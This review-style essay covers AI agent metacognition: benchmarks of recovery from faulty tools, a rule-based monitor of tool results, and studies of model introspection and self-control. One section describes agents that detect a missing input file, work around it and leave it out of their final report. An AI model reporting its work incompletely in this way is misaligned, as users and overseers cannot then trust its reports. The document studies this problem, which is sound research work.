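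They haven't run the tests, and their scores for typical agents are illustrative estimates. They cite an existing benchmark, MIRROR, which covers 16 models from eight laboratories. Its results show that models may have information about their own reliability but fail to use it when choosing what to do. The program that logs its errors but never uses the log has the same fault.

Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, describe the steps such an agent could follow. Most systems that check their own reasoning generate an answer and then verify it. Oh and Gobet add monitoring before the answer, because models that start with a poor approach rarely recover, at a loss of about 20 percent in accuracy. On each cycle, their algorithm does the following:

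1. Monitor: it retrieves what it knows about the task and about its own abilities, and judges how difficult the task is.
2. Generate: it chooses a strategy to suit that judgment and carries it out.
3. Verify: it assesses the result, checks whatever seems doubtful and updates its knowledge for the next cycle.

The algorithm comes from theories by the psychologist John Flavell and by Nelson and Narens. Translating Flavell's theory into code revealed that it doesn't say where the results of earlier cycles are kept, so an agent that followed it literally couldn't count repeated failures and might make the same broken tool call indefinitely. Oh and Gobet specify what a monitor could do but offer no experiment to test whether it helps.

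### Noticing that a tool is broken

Experiments with faulty tools show how well agents monitor a run without added components for doing so. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on ToolMaze, a set of 400 tasks that each require several simulated tools. In one task, the agent must find Apple's share price in euros by looking up the price and converting it. The agent attempts each task without faults and with each of four fault types, for a total of 2,000 cases.

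Some faults produce an error message, while silent faults, like the negative price, return a reply in the right format with the wrong content. Either type can be permanent or temporary, and retrying works if the fault is temporary. An agent recovers if it retries successfully, finds another route, or stops when there is none.

Zhu and colleagues also tested a prompt that warned the agents about tool failures and explained how to respond. The table shows the average recovery rates with this warning, as implied by their results.

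| | Temporary fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 81% | 38% |
| Silent | 28% | 18% |

Without the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 6 percent of tasks when one tool had a silent, temporary fault, compared with 77 percent when all the tools worked. With the warning, it completed 28 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 7 to 43 percent with the warning, still far below its 71 percent without faults. The warning didn't identify the broken tool, so these models must have been able to detect some faults that they didn't look for without it.

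Larger models were not much better at recovering. Among the six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 percentage points in tasks completed without faults, but only 5 points in recovery. This trend is based on only six models, from different developers, and newer models may recover more often.

*ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) provides a larger set of 6,800 tasks with injected faults and limits on steps, calls and retries. Methods that used the tools' specifications recovered better from certain faults. Overall success remained limited, in part because the tasks include denied permissions and failures that are hard to overcome.

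### Whether an added monitor is worth its computation

Panthi and Abdelfattah tested a program that checks tool results against rules it learned from runs in which the tools worked. For instance, if a price was positive in every example, the program learns the rule that the price should be positive. When a result breaks a rule, the program leaves the result in place and adds a message naming the broken rule and listing alternative tools. The agent can ignore the message. On the harder ToolMaze tasks, the rules caught about 80 percent of silent faults and raised a false alarm on 1.4 percent of correct results.

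The main experiment used 80 difficult ToolMaze tasks with silent faults and four models from DeepSeek and Qwen. The agents completed 35 of 320 runs (11 percent) without the monitor and 90 (28 percent) with it. Panthi and Abdelfattah repeated the test on the two DeepSeek models with up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning to see whether more reasoning would have the same effect. The table shows how many of 160 runs succeeded.

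| | No monitor | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| No extended reasoning | 27 | 50 |
| Up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning | 27 | 55 |

The monitor roughly doubled the number of successes in both conditions, while extra reasoning alone made no difference. This is good evidence that the monitor's benefit did not come from additional computation.

They also compared the monitor with a reviewing model based on Reinforced Agent, on 80 other tasks. The monitor raised completion by 15 points and cost by 7 percent. The reviewer raised completion by about 4 points, which was not statistically significant, and cost by 498 percent, because it could call the model up to five more times. The reviewer was an adaptation that used different models from the original, so a better reviewer might have done more. A fairer test of the reviewer's value would also give the plain agent six times the budget, for example by letting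 it attempt each task several times.

The monitor's benefit depended on the list of alternative tools in its message, so its success doesn't show that the agents' main problem was failing to detect faults. When Panthi and Abdelfattah removed the list, the benefit disappeared, and when they restored it, completion rose by 11 points. With the list included, a general caution worked about as well as a precise description of the fault. Giving the list at every step also worked about as well as giving it only after a suspicious result, though the test could have missed differences of less than about 18 points. Detection did clearly reduce the number of warnings, from about 600 per model to fewer than 100.

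An experiment with simple games also suggests that agents need help deciding what to do next. In *LUMINA*, Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026) gave agents different kinds of flawless information. Hints about the next step helped consistently, while an exact description of the current state helped only with some models and games. The agents often chose the right action at most steps and still failed, because small errors accumulate. An agent that is right at 98 percent of steps and can't recover from a mistake completes a 50-step task only 36 percent of the time.

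Adding a monitor helps less when the agent can finish a task despite the fault. In a simulated shop, the monitor raised completion from 6 to 20 of 50 tasks when an order had an impossible status. It made no difference when a total didn't add up; one of the DeepSeek models completed 35 of 50 of those tasks with or without it. On tasks with no faults, false alarms caused five runs to succeed and five others to fail.

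The rules also missed many faults they weren't designed to catch. Panthi and Abdelfattah had someone who didn't know the rules write new faults based on real incidents. The monitor caught 25 of the 30 faults that involved impossible values or missing fields, but only 6 of the 27 hidden in plausible text, and completion did not improve.

Anderson and colleagues' condition for useful monitoring applies here too, since the monitor's value depends on how often tools fail. On the average results, the monitor doesn't reduce success, however rare faults are. With the most pessimistic figures within the margin of error, it helps only if at least 32 percent of tasks have faults, far more than most users would tolerate.

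### Detecting a problem and reporting it

An agent can detect a problem, work around it and never tell the user. For example, if a user asks an agent to add up the sales figures in four files and one is missing, the agent may add up the other three and report the total without mentioning the missing file.

A user who reads only the final message can't tell whether the agent failed to notice that the file was missing or noticed and didn't report it. The record of the run can help distinguish the two. If the agent searched three other folders for the file, it had detected the problem. If it tried to open the file once and then continued as if it had read it, it is less clear whether the agent noticed.

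The distinction matters because an agent that overlooks problems needs better monitoring, while one that notices them but doesn't report them may only need to be told to do so. If an instruction to report every obstacle made omissions rarer, that would suggest that many of the omissions were failures of reporting. It wouldn't prove this, since the instruction may also make the agent look for obstacles more carefully.

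The harness could reduce the uncertainty by attaching a list of all error messages to the agent's final report. This would reveal a missing file but not a fault that produces no error message. In Panthi and Abdelfattah's test with faults from real incidents, wrong values spread to later steps in about one in five of the runs where this could be traced. About two-thirds of those runs still passed, so a success score can also miss such errors.

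### Are self-reports just imitation?

Agents could be more useful if they could report on their own internal processing, for example by saying that an answer was a guess. The main objection to trusting such reports is that language models learn from human writing, which is full of people describing their thoughts, so a model can produce a convincing description of doubt whether or not anything inside it corresponds to doubt. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, calls models "almost preternaturally ill-suited to trustworthy self reports".

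One way to answer the objection is to change a model's internal state and see whether its reports change accordingly. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic does this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), using a method called concept injection. For example, he records a model's activations on text in capital letters and subtracts its activations on a comparison text. The difference represents the concept "all caps". He tells the model that he may inject a thought, adds the difference to its activations, and asks whether it detects an injected thought.

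When Lindsey injected a concept at the right layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named it in about 20 percent of trials. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports that the production models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The models reported something unusual before they had written anything related to the concept, so they could not have inferred the injection from, for example, their own odd writing about shouting. Lindsey stresses that the models still usually fail and that other details in their reports may be invented.

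*Latent Introspection* (2026) rules out clues in the text more strictly. It injects a concept into the model during the first turn of a conversation, then removes the injection before asking about the concept in the second. The text of the first turn is the same with or without the injection, so a model that answers better than chance must be using its internal state.

Further evidence against pure imitation comes from comparing a model at different stages of training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 27B before and after developers trained it to act as an assistant. The earlier version, which had only learned to continue text, reported an injection in about 40 percent of trials whether or not there was one, as one would expect from imitation without access to internal states. The assistant version detected some injections and raised no false alarms.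 In another model, the ability to detect injections appeared only after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

The researchers also traced how the model detects the disturbance. Some of its features respond to the disturbance and suppress later "gate" features, which otherwise make the model answer no. When the researchers removed the model's learned tendency to refuse requests, detection rose from 11 to 64 percent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7 percent. A model can therefore carry information about its internal state that it doesn't report, much as an agent can leave an obstacle out of its final message.

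### What the models are detecting

Even if the reports depend on internal states, they may not involve a second layer of reasoning. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (*Can LLMs Introspect?*, 2026) point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number exceeded a threshold. The rule would be accurate, but it wouldn't represent the model's thoughts as thoughts. Lindsey also lists this kind of representation among his criteria for introspection, but acknowledges that his experiments don't demonstrate it directly.

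Singh and colleagues added a condition in which the prompt pushes the model toward a concept without any change to its activations. Four open-weight models often reported an injection in this condition too, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two cases. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models detect that something is unusual, not that someone has interfered with their internal states.

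*Latent Introspection* suggests a different interpretation. A prompt also changes a model's internal state, so a model that confuses the two may have access to the change but be unable to identify its source. Both interpretations fit the confusion. For an agent with a faulty price tool, the distinction may matter little, because a general signal that something is unusual would be enough to trigger a check.

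### Controlling internal states

Metacognition includes control as well as monitoring, so researchers have also tested whether models can control their activations. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, borrowed neurofeedback, in which people watch a measure of their own brain activity and learn to change it. They showed a model sentences labelled by the activations each one produced in that model. The model learned to predict the label of a new sentence and to write sentences that would receive a given label.

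A model could do both by working out what the labelled sentences have in common. For example, if the label tracks morality, the model only has to write about a kind act. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers that saw only the input text predicted some of the labels as well as the models did. When the researchers used labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would get by always giving the most common label.

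*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) had a model repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model received a score based on its activations and tried to raise it. Since the words never changed, the model could raise its score only by processing them differently. Across four models and three sets of sentences, the effects were small and inconsistent. With one set of sentences, the measured activity rose by a similar amount whether the score rewarded a rise, rewarded a fall or was random.

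Baldelli and colleagues combined both designs. When models could write their own sentences, Gemma 4 31B moved its score by 24 points on a 100-point scale. But when a different model wrote the sentences from the same feedback, Gemma's score moved about as far as that model's general skill at the task predicted, so writing one's own sentences gave no detectable advantage. With a fixed sentence, seven of ten models showed no control. The other three could separate high from low scores by up to 2 points, a real effect but probably too small to help an agent.

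### Measuring choices instead of words

Ackerman avoids self-reports, as researchers do when they study animals. In his Delegate Game, a model sees how well a teammate has answered some questions, then either answers each new question itself or delegates it to the teammate. A model with access to its own confidence should keep the questions it can answer and delegate the rest, and copying how people talk about doubt wouldn't help it do so.

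A model might still estimate difficulty from a question's topic or length, so Ackerman controlled for such features statistically. He then measured how closely each model's choices matched its correctness on the same questions in an earlier test. Many models showed some ability, and newer ones generally showed more. But the highest correlation across 17 models and four sets of questions was 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match.

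In Ackerman's Second Chance Game, a model is told that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, but not what that answer was. To avoid repeating it, the model has to work out what it would have said. Some recent models changed their answers more often in this game than when Ackerman told them only that the earlier answer had been lost. Simpler strategies could explain some of this success, but none that he tested could explain the results of OpenAI's GPT models.

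A model can score low in the Delegate Game even if it has information about its own confidence. The best correlation rose to nearly 0.5 when Ackerman compared the models' choices with the probabilities they had assigned to possible answers, rather than with whether they had been right. Some models hardly ever delegated, even to a teammate that had answered every question correctly. Ackerman suspects that their training made them reluctant to defer. If so, better access to their own confidence would not be enough to make them ask for help.
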